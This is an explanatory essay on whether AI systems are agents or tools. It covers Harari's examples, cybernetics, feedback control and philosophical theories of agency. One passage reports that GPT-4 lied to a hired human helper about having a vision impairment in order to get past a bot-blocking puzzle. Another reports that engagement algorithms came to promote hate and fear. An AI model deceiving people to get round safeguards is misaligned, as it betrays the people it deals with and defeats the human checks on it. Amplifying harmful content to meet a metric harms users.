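# Agency versus tool use: what separates an AI system that learns and changes from a pre-programmed machine

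## The claim that AI is an agent and not a tool

In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), the distinction between agents and tools concerns whether an AI system acts or is only something that people act with. People use a tool for their own ends and make the decisions about its use. An agent acts in pursuit of a goal, but what else agency requires is disputed. The Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari, author of *Sapiens* and *Nexus*, has brought the distinction to a wide audience. He holds that AI is an agent and not a tool, because it makes decisions, invents things and learns by itself.

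Harari likes to explain this with a coffee machine. He describes three versions in an October 2024 interview with the podcaster Rich Roll, transcribed in The Singju Post's *Our AI Future Is Way Worse Than You Think* (2024). The first makes coffee automatically, as its makers programmed it to, and learns nothing new. Harari calls it an automatic machine and says it is not AI, even if it is advertised as such. He complains that sellers now attach the label even to shoes. The second machine watches its owner for weeks and uses cues such as the owner's face and the time of day to predict that the owner will want an espresso. Before the owner presses any button, it tells them it has already made one. The third invents a drink that no human has thought of, the "Bestpresso", and has a cup of that ready instead.

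He told the story again, more briefly, to the journalist Andrew Ross Sorkin. In that version, which appears in The Singju Post's *We Can Split The Atom But Not Distinguish Truth*, he first says that a machine counts as AI only if it learns by itself and, in the end, also decides and invents by itself. The espresso machine passes two of these three tests, learning and deciding, since it has learned a person's habits and acted on them without an order. A machine can do one without the other. A coffee machine with a timer brews at seven with nobody in the kitchen but has learned nothing, while another machine might learn its owner's habits and only display a suggestion.

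Harari also compares AI with older technologies. In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview with Noema magazine from before the 2024 American election, he contrasts it with the printing press and the atom bomb. People invented both, and people decided what to print and which cities to bomb. AI, he says, is starting to make such decisions itself, eventually including which new AIs to develop. In *Artificial Intelligence*, an essay for the bookseller Barnes & Noble, he uses the press to make a point about invention, writing that Gutenberg's press could copy the Bible but could not write a new commentary on it, let alone a new holy book.

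At Davos in January 2026, Harari illustrated the claim with a knife. A person decides whether to use a knife to cut salad or to murder someone, but AI is a knife that can make that decision by itself and can also invent new kinds of knives, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026). He comes closest to formally defining the terms in an interview with the Spanish newspaper El País, published as *Yuval Noah Harari* (Jiménez Barca, 2026). There he says that a tool is something in your hands that you fully control, and an agent is an entity that makes decisions. His examples are nuclear energy, which does not decide whether to destroy a city or to light it, and a drone with AI on board, which could decide which of two buildings to crash into. As an example of invention, he cites AlphaGo, the Google program that beat the world champion at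 the board game Go in 2016 with a new way of playing, as Infobae's *Yuval Noah Harari* (2026) reports from the same interview. He also used the knife in a lecture in Prague, contrasting it with AI as an agent that decides and has new ideas, according to iDNES.cz's *Do Prahy dorazil slavný intelektuál Harari. Předpovídá budoucnost s AI*.

Harari argues that AI has already acted as an agent. His main example is the recommendation algorithm, the software that picks what a user of Facebook, YouTube or TikTok sees next. The companies gave these algorithms the goal of raising "user engagement", meaning time spent on the platform. He told Roll that the algorithms experimented on billions of people and found that hate, fear and greed were the surest way to hold attention. Nobody at the companies had told them to promote these emotions. Harari calls these systems very primitive AIs, but he holds that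 what they promoted in Myanmar contributed to the ethnic cleansing of the Rohingya between 2016 and 2018, when nobody at Facebook's headquarters spoke Burmese. He adds, in The Singju Post's transcript, that he does not mean to absolve the humans.

Harari gives a newer example in the Sorkin interview. By his account, OpenAI's GPT-4 could not solve a picture puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, so it turned to a site where people hire helpers. When the helper grew suspicious and asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 answered that it had a vision impairment. Harari says in The Singju Post's transcript that nobody told it to lie or told it which lie would work.

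### Programs, trained models and AI agents

The plain coffee machine, like a thermostat, is an automaton, a machine that runs without a person at each step but only by rules its makers fixed. The rules may be built into springs and levers or written in a program, a list of instructions that a programmer wrote by hand. When someone presses button two, for example, the machine grinds eight grams of coffee, heats the water to 93 degrees and pumps for 25 seconds. Anyone who can read the program can find the lines that produce the espresso, and somebody has to edit those lines to get a different espresso.

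Predicting what a particular owner wants is harder to write down, because no programmer knows how that owner looks before an espresso. Engineers get round this by writing a formula with adjustable numbers in it, which they call weights, together with a procedure that adjusts the weights in the light of examples. The procedure is training, and the formula with its weights is a model. A toy version shows how it goes. Let the machine have two clues, x₁ (1 in the morning, otherwise 0) and x₂ (1 if the owner looks tired, otherwise 0), and let it compute the probability p that the owner wants an espresso as

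p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b))

where w₁, w₂ and b are the weights. All three start at zero, which makes p equal to 0.5, no better than a coin toss. One morning the owner comes in tired and takes an espresso. The right answer was 1, so the error is 0.5. Training now moves each weight by, for instance, half the error times its clue (b has no clue and moves by half the error), and all three go to 0.25. On the next tired morning the sum in the formula is 0.75, and p comes out at about 0.68.

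The programmer wrote the formula and the procedure for correcting it, but did not write 0.25, and could not tell from the code alone what the machine will pour in a given kitchen. A modern neural network is a far larger formula, often with billions of weights, and an engineer cannot easily work out what it will do even from a complete printout of those weights. The corrections may come from examples with known answers (supervised learning) or from a score for how an action turned out (reinforcement learning). Either way, the result is what engineers call a policy, a rule for picking an output in each situation. Hand-written programs also have policies, but their programmers wrote those rules directly.

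A language model is a neural network trained on enormous quantities of text. Training adjusts the network's weights so that it gets better at predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Further training, partly on people's ratings of its answers, turns the predictor into an assistant such as ChatGPT. Developers normally freeze the weights before release, so conversations with users don't change them, though the model can draw on the conversation so far and on any notes the software has saved. At Davos, Harari answered the complaint that all this is only glorified autocomplete by asking his listeners whether they knew where their own next word came from.

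In software, an AI agent is a language model that carries out multi-step tasks by using programs, files and websites. A surrounding program gives the model a task, and the model outputs a command, such as a search or a piece of code to run. The program executes the command and returns the result to the model, which outputs the next command. This loop continues until the model outputs a message that the task is complete or someone stops it. Confusingly, engineers call the programs the model can use its "tools".

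### The argument in steps

Harari does not set out his claim as a formal argument, but the interviews together yield one that runs roughly like this:

1. A tool is something that people fully control, and it makes no decisions.
2. Anything that makes decisions by itself is an agent.
3. AI makes decisions by itself.
4. AI invents new things by itself.
5. AI learns and changes by itself.
6. Therefore AI is an agent and not a tool.

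The conclusion that AI is an agent and not a tool follows from the premises about tools, agents and decisions, without relying on invention or learning. Harari thinks nobody can foresee AI's decisions because AI can invent and learn. In the Noema interview, Harari makes this unpredictability part of the definition of AI, so a system is not AI if people can anticipate everything it does.

Every premise contains an ambiguous word. In premise 1 it is "control". A cook controls a knife throughout the cut, but nobody has that kind of control over a bomb once it has left the aircraft. Harari still counts the atom bomb as a tool, so he presumably means control over whether and where to use a thing, rather than over everything it does afterwards. The most ambiguous word is "agent", in premise 2, which engineers apply much more freely than philosophers do.

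In premise 3, "decides" may mean only that something inside the system determines which of several possible outputs it produces, as when an algorithm ranks one video above another. It may also mean that the system weighs reasons and forms an intention. The phrase "by itself", which occurs in four of the five premises, is harder to pin down. It can mean that no operator gives an order at the moment of action, that the designers neither chose nor knew what the system would do, or that the goal is the system's own.

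In two of Harari's examples, people set the goal and the machine finds the means. Media companies set the goal of engagement, and their algorithms worked out how to achieve it. In the El País interview, as Infobae reports it, he imagines giving an AI millions of dollars and telling it to make more, which leaves the buying and selling to the machine. At Davos, he instead contrasted AI with corporations and with Hindu gods, which Indian law can treat as legal persons. Human trustees decide when a god sues, but he argued that an AI could make that decision with no executive or trustee behind it. Such an AI would act independently of an operator, though the example leaves open who wanted the lawsuit.

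"Invents", in premise 4, could cover making anything new to the system, or only something new to humanity, as the Bestpresso is. "Learns", in premise 5, doesn't distinguish learning before use from learning during use. The espresso machine learns from its owner in the kitchen, whereas a typical language model has done most of its learning before anyone uses it.

Harari also uses the term "AI" in two ways. He tells Roll that a machine without these abilities is not really an AI, which makes premises 3 to 5 true by definition and leaves open which products on the market qualify. But when he points to AlphaGo or Facebook's algorithms, the same premises are claims about existing machines, and evidence could count against them.

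The conclusion that AI is "an agent and not a tool" is questionable because it assumes that nothing can be both. According to Digital Watch, Harari told the half-legendary story of Vortigern at Davos. Vortigern, a king of the Britons, brought over Anglo-Saxon mercenaries to fight the Picts and the Scots. The mercenaries won, saw that the country was rich and weak, and took it. Harari argues that leaders understand this risk with hired soldiers but overlook it with AI. But Vortigern used the mercenaries for his own ends, at least for a while, even though they were agents the whole time. Others hold that AI remains a tool, however much it does unattended, because people build it, choose its goals and decide where to use it.

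### Two uses of the word "agent"

Computer scientists have been calling programs agents for about half a century without agreeing on a definition. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) traces the word from a 1973 paper through the textbooks. In 1995, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig required an agent to operate autonomously, perceive its environment, persist over time, adapt to change, and create and pursue goals. The same year, Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings distinguished a weak notion of agency, which requires autonomy, interaction with other agents, responsiveness and initiative, from a stronger one that adds knowledge, belief, intention and obligation. They also worried that "agent" might become a "noise term". Company definitions have looser requirements. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, counts any system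 that uses a language model to decide an application's control flow, meaning which step the program runs next.

Bent proposes three minimum requirements for an agent. It must have a measurable and lasting effect on its environment, pursue goals through several steps, and keep track of state from one interaction to the next. Learning is not required; Bent treats it as a matter of degree among systems that already qualify. These criteria fit poorly with Harari's coffee machine examples, because Bent counts an ordinary robot vacuum cleaner as an agent even though it cannot improve with experience, and excludes a simple chatbot however much it was trained.

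Philosophers tend to require more than this for agency. *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* (Facal, 2026) reports on a May 2026 symposium of philosophers and AI researchers held by the Montreal research consortium IVADO. Anandi Hattiangadi, a philosopher at Stockholm University, argued that current language models are not agents in any meaningful sense because they have no beliefs, desires or intentions and only reproduce patterns in linguistic data. Xabier Barandiaran, of the University of the Basque Country, reserved the word "agent" for things that actively maintain themselves and for which some outcomes matter, such as organisms. He suggested that today's AI is intelligence without agency.

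Opinion did not divide neatly by profession, though. Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, wanted to distinguish levels of agency instead of asking whether AI systems are "really" agents. Minimal agency requires goal-directed behaviour, interaction with an environment and adaptive autonomy. Intentional agency adds beliefs, desires and intentions, and rational agency adds the capacity to revise these in the light of reasons. Speakers also disagreed about whether agency requires consciousness. Harari sees no evidence that AIs feel anything but still considers them agents.

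Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre of McGill University says in Facal's report that philosophers expect an agent to have interactivity, adaptability and self-directedness. AI agents have the first two, he says, but their goals still come from outside. By that measure, even the Bestpresso machine lacks self-directedness if its makers gave it the goal of pleasing whoever walks into the kitchen.

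## Pursuing a goal: thermostats and homing torpedoes

Whether a machine's goals are its own matters only if it has goals. Engineers had a minimal sense of "having a goal" long before language models existed, and the standard example is the thermostat. It works by feedback control, which means it measures a condition, compares it with a target and acts to reduce the difference.

Take a thermostat set to 20 °C in a room at 18 °C. Its sensor, for instance a small resistor that conducts electricity better as it warms up, supplies a reading, T. A comparator subtracts that reading from the set point to give the error:

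e = 20 − T

The error is now 2 degrees. A switch starts the boiler when the error reaches 0.5 and stops it when the error reaches −0.5. Between those values it leaves the boiler as it is. So the boiler starts, and as the room warms, the reading climbs and the error shrinks. The boiler stops at 20.5 °C and starts again when the room cools to 19.5 °C. Without the gap between the two thresholds, the boiler would switch on and off every few moments.

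Engineers call this feedback negative because each correction opposes the error. Positive feedback magnifies a change, as when a microphone too close to a loudspeaker picks up its own amplified sound and howls. *The Engineering of Purpose*, a chapter of the book *The Things We Do*, traces negative feedback back to Ktesibios, a barber and mechanic in Alexandria in the third century BC. He kept the water in his clock at a constant level, much as a float valve does in a toilet tank. In 1788 James Watt used negative feedback to steady the steam engine. When the engine sped up, two metal balls on a spinning shaft flew apart, and their movement reduced the flow of steam.

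A heater on a timer runs for two hours every morning, however warm the room is and whether or not somebody has left a window open. A thermostat's feedback loop makes up for the open window, although the thermostat cannot detect windows. *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose*, another chapter of the same book, gives the example of a car's cruise control, which senses only speed but holds 65 miles per hour on a hill, in a headwind or with a heavy trailer attached. The chapter also concludes that a control system controls what it senses, not what it does. If someone puts a hot lamp under the thermostat, the thermostat will stay warm while the room gets cold.

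### The classification of 1943

During the Second World War, the physiologist Rosenblueth, the mathematician Wiener and the engineer Bigelow used feedback to define purpose. Their paper, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), classified all kinds of behaviour in machines and organisms (teleology is explanation by ends or goals). The paper grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's attempt to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the device did not succeed, but the work led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour in terms of negative feedback. The paper became a founding text of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things.

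The paper considers only what goes into an object and what comes out, and ignores what the object is made of. It defines "behaviour" as any change in an object relative to its surroundings. It divides behaviour four times, and each division after the first splits only the left-hand class of the row above.

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Does the object supply the energy for what it does? | Active | Passive: a thrown object, a soaring bird |
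| Can an observer interpret the behaviour as directed at a goal? | Purposeful | Purposeless: a roulette wheel, a clock |
| Do signals from the goal correct the behaviour on the way? | With feedback: a target-seeking torpedo | Without feedback: a snake's strike at a frog |
| Does the behaviour anticipate where the goal will be? | Predictive: a cat running to where the mouse is heading | Non-predictive: an amoeba following a source |

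A goal, in this scheme, is a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation, in time or space, to some other object or event. A clock is not purposeful in this sense. People design clocks for a purpose and the hands move in perfect order, but they move towards no final position. A gun is not purposeful in itself either, since it can just as well be fired at random. By contrast, Rosenblueth and colleagues call machines with target-seeking mechanisms, such as some torpedoes, intrinsically purposeful. A torpedo that homes by sound, for example, can compare the noise on its two sides and turn towards the louder. If the ship turns, the torpedo turns after it, and hitting the ship is the final condition that explains these turns.

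They admit that the phrase "can interpret as directed at a goal" is vague, but defend it on the grounds that people know purpose from their own voluntary acts. Someone who lifts a glass of water to drink chooses the purpose, not the particular muscle contractions, which follow automatically. They also found that such acts fail in similar ways in machines and people. A light-seeking machine that overcorrects will swing in ever larger arcs until it misses its target. Patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain at the back of the skull, swing the glass in a similar way and spill the water. The authors suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control feedback in purposeful movement.

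The scheme's third division, between purposeful behaviour with and without feedback, is unclear. A machine that cannot detect light, but that somebody has aimed at a lamp in advance, counts as purposeful without feedback. Yet it is hard to see how it differs from an aimed gun, which the scheme excludes. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" also states that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, which would leave the class without feedback empty. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, a dissertation on purpose in biology, suggests that the paper uses "feedback" in two ways. A signal from the frog sets off the snake's strike, but only the torpedo receives signals throughout. On either reading, the torpedo differs from the gun mainly because it continuously corrects its course.

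Above that line, the scheme separates behaviour only by degree. A cat chasing a mouse makes a first-order prediction because it predicts only the mouse's path. A person throwing a stone at a moving target has to predict the paths of both the target and the stone. The paper suggested that humans might differ from other mammals partly in their ability to make higher-order predictions. It found no difference in kind between the behaviour of machines and that of organisms, though it noted that no machine could yet write a Sanskrit–Mandarin dictionary.

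### Taylor's objection and the reply

In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), the philosopher Richard Taylor attacked nearly every definition in the paper. He pointed out that if behaviour is any change with respect to the surroundings, a still object behaves whenever things move around it. His more serious objection was that if a goal is a relation to some object in the environment, that object has to exist. But knights searched for the Holy Grail, and no signals from the Grail can have guided them. As Nahas relates the argument, even the torpedo fits the definition badly, because its goal is the destruction of the ship rather than the ship itself, and no destroyed ship exists at launch. The American philosopher Ralph Barton Perry had seen the difficulty in 1918, when he described someone hunting for a pin where there is none.

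An engineer could answer that a room at 20 °C doesn't exist either while the thermometer reads 18, but the thermostat contains something that represents it, such as the position of the dial or a stored number. The boiler starts because of this present setting, not the future temperature. The goal can therefore guide behaviour without existing yet and without the future affecting the past. However, this answer depends on the machine's internal structure, which "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) excludes from its analysis.

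Rosenblueth and Wiener replied to Taylor the same year in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior* (1950), remarking that he emphatically objected to almost everything in the original paper. They described a car that follows a man down a road in order to run him over, and asked what difference it makes to the analysis whether the driver is a human being or a set of mechanical sense organs and controls. They kept outward behaviour as the criterion, holding that an observer has to recognise purpose from the nature of the act, not from speculation about the structure of the thing that performs it.

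The car is a good example for their side, since the man on the road would be wise to run in either case. But their reply also widened the class of purposeful things. Nahas notes that it now included passive behaviour, such as the movement of a compass needle. If a needle that settles towards north has a purpose, so do many things that nobody would call agents.

Taylor replied again and proposed his own account, in which a thing behaves purposefully when it desires an outcome and acts in a way it believes will bring that outcome about. He allowed that both the desire and the belief could be unconscious. For example, a man who sits down on a chair without thinking still believes, in a broad sense, that it will hold him. This account seems to exclude the torpedo, unless a torpedo can have beliefs.

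The philosopher Hans Jonas separately objected that cybernetics confuses serving a purpose with carrying one out. The torpedo serves the navy's purpose. Nahas sides with Jonas and argues that an artefact's purpose always derives from an agent who makes or uses it, so nobody can explain agency by starting from artefacts. *The Things We Do* puts a similar contrast in engineering terms. A driver can reset a cruise control's target speed by pressing buttons, but nobody can reset the driver's target speed that way. If a passenger asks the driver to slow down, the driver may speed up to annoy the passenger. This difference is real, but it concerns where the goal comes from. Jonas's point therefore does not show that the torpedo fails to pursue the ship.

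### Beliefs, desires and the intentional stance

John McCarthy, the computer scientist who named artificial intelligence, was willing to say that machines as simple as thermostats have beliefs. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), he credited the thermostat with three: that the room is too cold, that it is too hot, and that it is all right. Each belief corresponds to a physical state of the device and leads to the appropriate action if the thermostat "wants" the room to be at the set temperature. The thermostat doesn't need to understand the sentences people use to describe its beliefs, and it has no beliefs about what heat is or about itself.

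McCarthy considered it legitimate to ascribe beliefs to a machine when doing so conveys the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps someone understand, predict or repair the machine. He conceded that nobody needs beliefs to understand a thermostat, but chose the example because it is simple enough to show everything the ascription involves. Ascribing beliefs becomes practically useful with systems whose workings people know only in part. He compared the thermostat to the numbers 0 and 1. A person who only ever dealt with empty sets and single objects would hardly need arithmetic, but it would be odd to build a number system without 0 and 1.

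John Searle, a philosopher at Berkeley, thought that attributing beliefs to thermostats showed McCarthy's whole approach to be absurd. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he replied that the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, so a theory that can't distinguish them fails as a theory of the mind. McCarthy can say that some systems have richer beliefs than others, and that a thermostat's three beliefs are very few. Whether that reply is convincing depends on whether one takes "belief" to name something with a hidden nature or a role in explaining what a system does.

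The American philosopher Daniel Dennett developed the second view most fully, especially in *The Intentional Stance* (1987). He distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, we use its material makeup and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume it will work as its makers intended, so we can predict that an alarm clock set for seven will ring at seven without knowing its mechanism. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it should believe given its situation and what it should want, and predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

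Dennett's favourite case was the chess computer. Predicting its next move from the voltages in its circuits is hopeless, and even the programmer cannot easily predict it from the program. An opponent who knows the rules and assumes that the computer wants to win can predict its move quite well by looking for the best one on the board. For Dennett, a system whose behaviour people can predict reliably and in detail by this method has beliefs and desires in the fullest sense, and no further fact is needed.

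The obvious objection is that the method works on anything. In Dennett's own example, we suppose that the lectern in a lecture hall believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would keep still, and the lectern does keep still, so the prediction always succeeds.

Dennett answered that attributing wishes to the lectern predicts only what everyone already knew, that it would stay put. The intentional stance is useful where it yields predictions that people could not otherwise get, or could get only with far more work. It saves an enormous amount of work with a chess computer but little with a thermostat, because anyone who knows the two switching temperatures can predict the thermostat perfectly. Dennett accepted thermostats as a minimal case and saw no sharp boundary between them and more complex systems.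 A thermostat's switch could regulate the water in a tank if it were connected to a different sensor, so it hardly makes sense to insist that its state is about warmth. As the device gains more ways of sensing the room and acting on it, fewer situations fit what goes on inside it.

This makes agency look like a matter of convenience. Beings that could compute every particle in a human body would not need beliefs and desires to predict what a person does, so perhaps people would not be agents to them. Dennett replied that such beings would miss a real pattern. When someone telephones a stockbroker to buy shares, countless different movements of mouth, hand and keyboard could have produced the same purchase. A calculation that follows each particle would predict the purchase but would not reveal that all those other movements would have produced it too. This reply is weaker for thermostats,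 which can act only by switching the boiler.

Stan Franklin and Art Graesser's *Is It an Agent, or Just a Program?* (1996) compares existing definitions of an agent and proposes one for autonomous agents. An autonomous agent belongs to an environment that it keeps sensing and acting on. It does this to serve "its own agenda", and its actions now make a difference to what it will sense later. By this definition, a thermostat qualifies, though at the bottom of the scale, along with bacteria. A payroll program takes in data and prints cheques, but it does not qualify because the cheques do not normally change what it will read next, and it stops when the run is over. A spelling checker that runs only when someone calls it up fails for the same reasons, though one that corrects mistakes as the writer types might qualify.

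Franklin and Graesser also make the closed loop essential, which brings their definition close to the position of "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943). The weak part of their definition is the phrase "its own agenda". It seems to mean only that the device holds its goal and needs no further instruction. It can hardly mean a goal that nobody else supplied, because they count a thermostat as an agent even though a person set the dial.

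### Two attempts at a formal test

Dennett's remark about earning its keep suggests a calculation. One could write down the best mechanical description of a system and the best description in terms of goals, and see which predicts its behaviour better. Laurent Orseau and colleagues proposed such a test in *Agents and Devices* (2018). A "device", in their terms, is a system that one describes directly by a rule from inputs to outputs. An "agent" is a system that one describes by saying what it is trying to achieve and letting the outputs follow. Given some observed behaviour b, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives

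P(agent | b) = P(b | agent) · P(agent) / [P(b | agent) · P(agent) + P(b | device) · P(device)]

Here P(agent) and P(device) are the observer's starting probabilities, and P(b | agent) is the probability of the system's behavior under a goal-based description. Since the observer doesn't know the goal, P(b | agent) is a weighted average over many candidate goals. P(b | device) is likewise an average over many mechanical rules. The researchers tried the method on the paths of an object in a small simulated world of squares.

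In an invented example of the calculation, an object moves ten squares. The goal-based description gives equal weight to twenty possible targets and assumes that an object heading for a target takes the right step nine times in ten. The mechanical description gives equal weight to four rules, "keep going" north, east, south or west, and assumes that the object obeys its rule nine times in ten and otherwise moves in one of the other three directions at random.

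Suppose the object travels ten squares due east and only one target fits this path. The goal-based description gives the path a probability of 0.9¹⁰ ÷ 20, or about 0.017, and the mechanical one gives 0.9¹⁰ ÷ 4, or about 0.087. With even odds at the start, the probability that the object is an agent falls to about 17 per cent. Now suppose a wall is in the way, and the object goes three squares north, four east and three south, which is the only shortest route to one of the targets. The goal-based description again gives about 0.017. Under the mechanical rules, this path requires at least six slips and its probability drops below one in a billion, so the object is almost certainly an agent.

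Somebody could make the mechanical description fit perfectly by adding the rule "three north, four east, three south". But there are a great many rules of that length, so each should get a small share of the weight. The rule will also fail as soon as the wall moves, whereas the goal-based description will still work unchanged, which is a good reason to prefer it.

On this test the thermostat probably counts as a device. "On at 19.5, off at 20.5" is about as short as a rule can be, while a description by goals has to name the goal and also say how boilers affect rooms. The same goes for a torpedo that simply turns towards the louder side, but not for one that plans a path around a headland to reach a ship. The test therefore sets a much higher bar than feedback, which is where "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" drew the line in 1943. But any agent also has some rule from inputs to outputs,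 and somebody has to choose which rules and goals to compare and how much weight to give each. The researchers therefore call their definition of agency relative.

David Abel and colleagues, in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), argue that no definition can avoid this. They start from four properties that Xabier Barandiaran and other theorists had proposed as essential to an agent. It is an individual distinct from its surroundings, it is the source of its own actions, it has a goal or norm, and it adapts. Abel and colleagues argue that whether a system has any of the four depends on choices made by whoever describes it, and they call a set of such choices a reference frame. Their claim is philosophical more than mathematical, but one can put it in symbols by saying that agency is not a quantity A(system) but always

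A(system, frame)

The thermostat illustrates all four. The box on the wall supplies no heat, so it is active in the 1943 sense only if the boiler counts as part of it. Its switch starts the boiler, but so, in a way, does the cold front outside or the person who turned the dial. Its goal is 20 °C, but if "obey the laws of physics" also counts as a goal, then every object has a goal and achieves it. The thermostat adapts to the weather if adapting means turning the boiler on and off, but not if it means changing the rule it follows, which stays fixed. Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders made a related point earlier using what they called levels of abstraction.

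Agency can depend on a frame of reference without being arbitrary. A passenger's speed is zero relative to the train and 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track, and both figures are correct. But physics has exact rules for converting between frames, while nobody has agreed on which frames are reasonable for agency. Until someone does, two people can apply the same four criteria to the same machine and disagree without either being wrong about the machine.

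### Where goal pursuit leaves Harari's examples

The feedback criterion separates some of the things Harari compares. A recommendation algorithm that keeps adjusting what it shows to raise viewing time receives signals from its goal and corrects its behavior along the way, while a knife, a printing press and a bomb in free fall do neither. To that extent he is right that AI differs from those older inventions.

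His plain coffee machine is a worse example for him. It has to heat its water to 93 degrees, and to do that reliably it needs a thermostat, which measures the temperature and switches the heater accordingly. By the standard of 1943, the thermostat already pursues a goal. If that were enough for agency, a toilet tank and the coffee machine he calls merely automatic would both contain agents.

A stricter test, such as the comparison of predictions in *Agents and Devices*, excludes the toilet tank and favours systems that reach the same end by many routes. It measures this flexibility but not how the system acquired it, so a hand-written chess program can pass. A thermostat pursues 20 °C without having learned anything, and if someone replaced its heater with a cooler, it would go on chilling a cold room. Pursuing a goal also does not show who chose the goal, or whether anyone may blame the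 system that pursues it. The homing torpedo steers itself to the ship, but it is still a weapon that a crew uses for its own ends.

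## Whether agency needs consciousness

Some philosophers hold that only conscious beings can act. On their view, a homing torpedo steers toward a ship but does not act, because it presumably feels nothing. This is a problem for Harari, who says that AI systems make decisions but that he sees no evidence they have experiences. If these philosophers are right, he has no grounds for calling these systems agents.

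### The standard theory of action

A woman who raises her arm to stop a taxi is acting, but she isn't acting if her arm flies up in a spasm, even though the two movements may look the same. On the standard theory, an action is behaviour that the agent's beliefs, desires or intentions cause in the right way. In the first case, her arm goes up because she wants a taxi and believes that raising it will stop one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* sets out this theory and describes it as possibly the most widely accepted theory of intentional action.

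The American philosopher Donald Davidson gave the theory its modern form in 1963, and he also explained why it needs the words "in the right way". In his example, a climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that letting go would rid him of both. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens and the man falls. The climber's desire and belief caused the movement that satisfied the desire, but he did not drop the man intentionally. Philosophers still disagree about how to exclude such cases. Many require the intention to guide the movement throughout, as a torpedo corrects its course all the way to the ship, and not just start it.

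Nothing in the theory mentions experience. To reach the conclusion that a mindless thing cannot act, one has to add a premise about what beliefs and desires are:

1. Whatever acts has intentional states, such as beliefs, desires and intentions.
2. Only conscious beings have genuine intentional states.
3. Therefore, whatever is not conscious does not act.

A state is "intentional", in the technical sense used here, if it is about something, as the belief that it is raining is about the weather. Davidson is the classic defender of the first premise, and John Searle of the second.

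Some recent writing on AI relies on one or both. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) notes that artificial agents are not known to have mental states in the traditional sense, which suggests that they lack the fundamental characteristics of genuine agency. *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) includes consciousness in its definition of agency, which requires an intention of one's own, an internal representation of the situation, a possible alternative outcome, a moment of conscious decision and responsibility. It argues that ChatGPT's answers vary only because its developers built in random parameters. Wong (2025) complains that writers who treat artificial systems as agents assume that such systems can act, without asking whether or how they can.

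### Searle's case for consciousness

Searle's best-known argument, in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, concerns understanding. He imagined himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese characters and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He looks up the shapes, follows the rules and passes back other shapes, which the people outside read as sensible answers. He understands no Chinese, however good the answers are, and a computer running the same rules has nothing he lacks. Some critics replied that the whole system of man, boxes and rulebook understands Chinese. Searle answered that if he memorised the rulebook and worked outdoors, the whole system would be inside him and he still wouldn't understand a word.

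The Chinese room argument still has supporters, including a speaker in Public Seminar (2025) who says that it absolutely stands and compares talk of machines that understand to seeing faces in clouds. But the argument is about meaning, and by itself it does not show that meaning requires experience. Searle made that connection later, mainly in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992). A thirsty woman's desire for water is about water whatever anyone else thinks, whereas the label on a bottle is about water only because people read it that way. Her desire also presents water under a particular aspect. If she has never heard of chemistry, she can want water without wanting H₂O, even though they are the same substance. Searle thought that only her conscious experience, and no facts about her neurons or behaviour, could settle which of the two she wants. He concluded that a state is genuinely mental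 only if it is conscious or could in principle become conscious.

The words "could in principle" allow for both ordinary unconscious beliefs and habits. Someone who is asleep still believes that Paris is in France, and would be aware of it if a friend woke her and asked. A driver deep in conversation changes gear without thinking about it, but changing gear is still something he does. *AI Narrative Breakdown* requires a "moment of conscious decision", which seems to exclude the driver, so that requirement is too strong even for people.

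Searle's own rule has awkward consequences too. When someone looks at a table, her visual system works out its edges from the light on her retina, and she can never become aware of those computations. Psychologists say that the brain states involved represent edges, partly because they can be wrong about them, as in optical illusions. Searle had to say that these states are mere physiology and represent nothing. Behaviour may also be able to distinguish wanting water from wanting H₂O, since someone who wants water but knows no chemistry will take the bottle marked "water" and leave the one marked "H₂O". Searle could answer that some other interpretation will always fit her behaviour, but this may be true of her feelings as well.

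Some accounts of intentional states do not mention experience. The American philosopher Fred Dretske explained what a state is about by what it has come to indicate through learning, and Dennett holds that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them to it predicts what it does. Even Taylor, who denied that the torpedo has a purpose, allowed that the beliefs and desires behind an action can be unconscious. These views do not refute Searle, but anyone who uses his premise against AI agents is relying on one side of an open dispute about the mind. *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (2026) describes the question of whether agency requires consciousness as open, which reflects the same dispute. It favors the term "agentic", which can describe a system without implying that it is an agent.

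### Bacteria

The premise that all action requires intentional states may hold only for one kind of action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Agency* treats the standard theory as an account of one central kind of agency, intentional agency, and the main entry says that beings incapable of intentional action seem able to exhibit genuine agency. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) describes a stronger position, the non-intentional view, which holds that authentic agency doesn't require a prior intention or plan. The paper traces this view to Carl Ginet, Timothy O'Connor and E. J. Lowe. Its own account of AI agency doesn't require humanlike mental states. A robot may navigate a room and do complicated work there without humanlike beliefs about the room.

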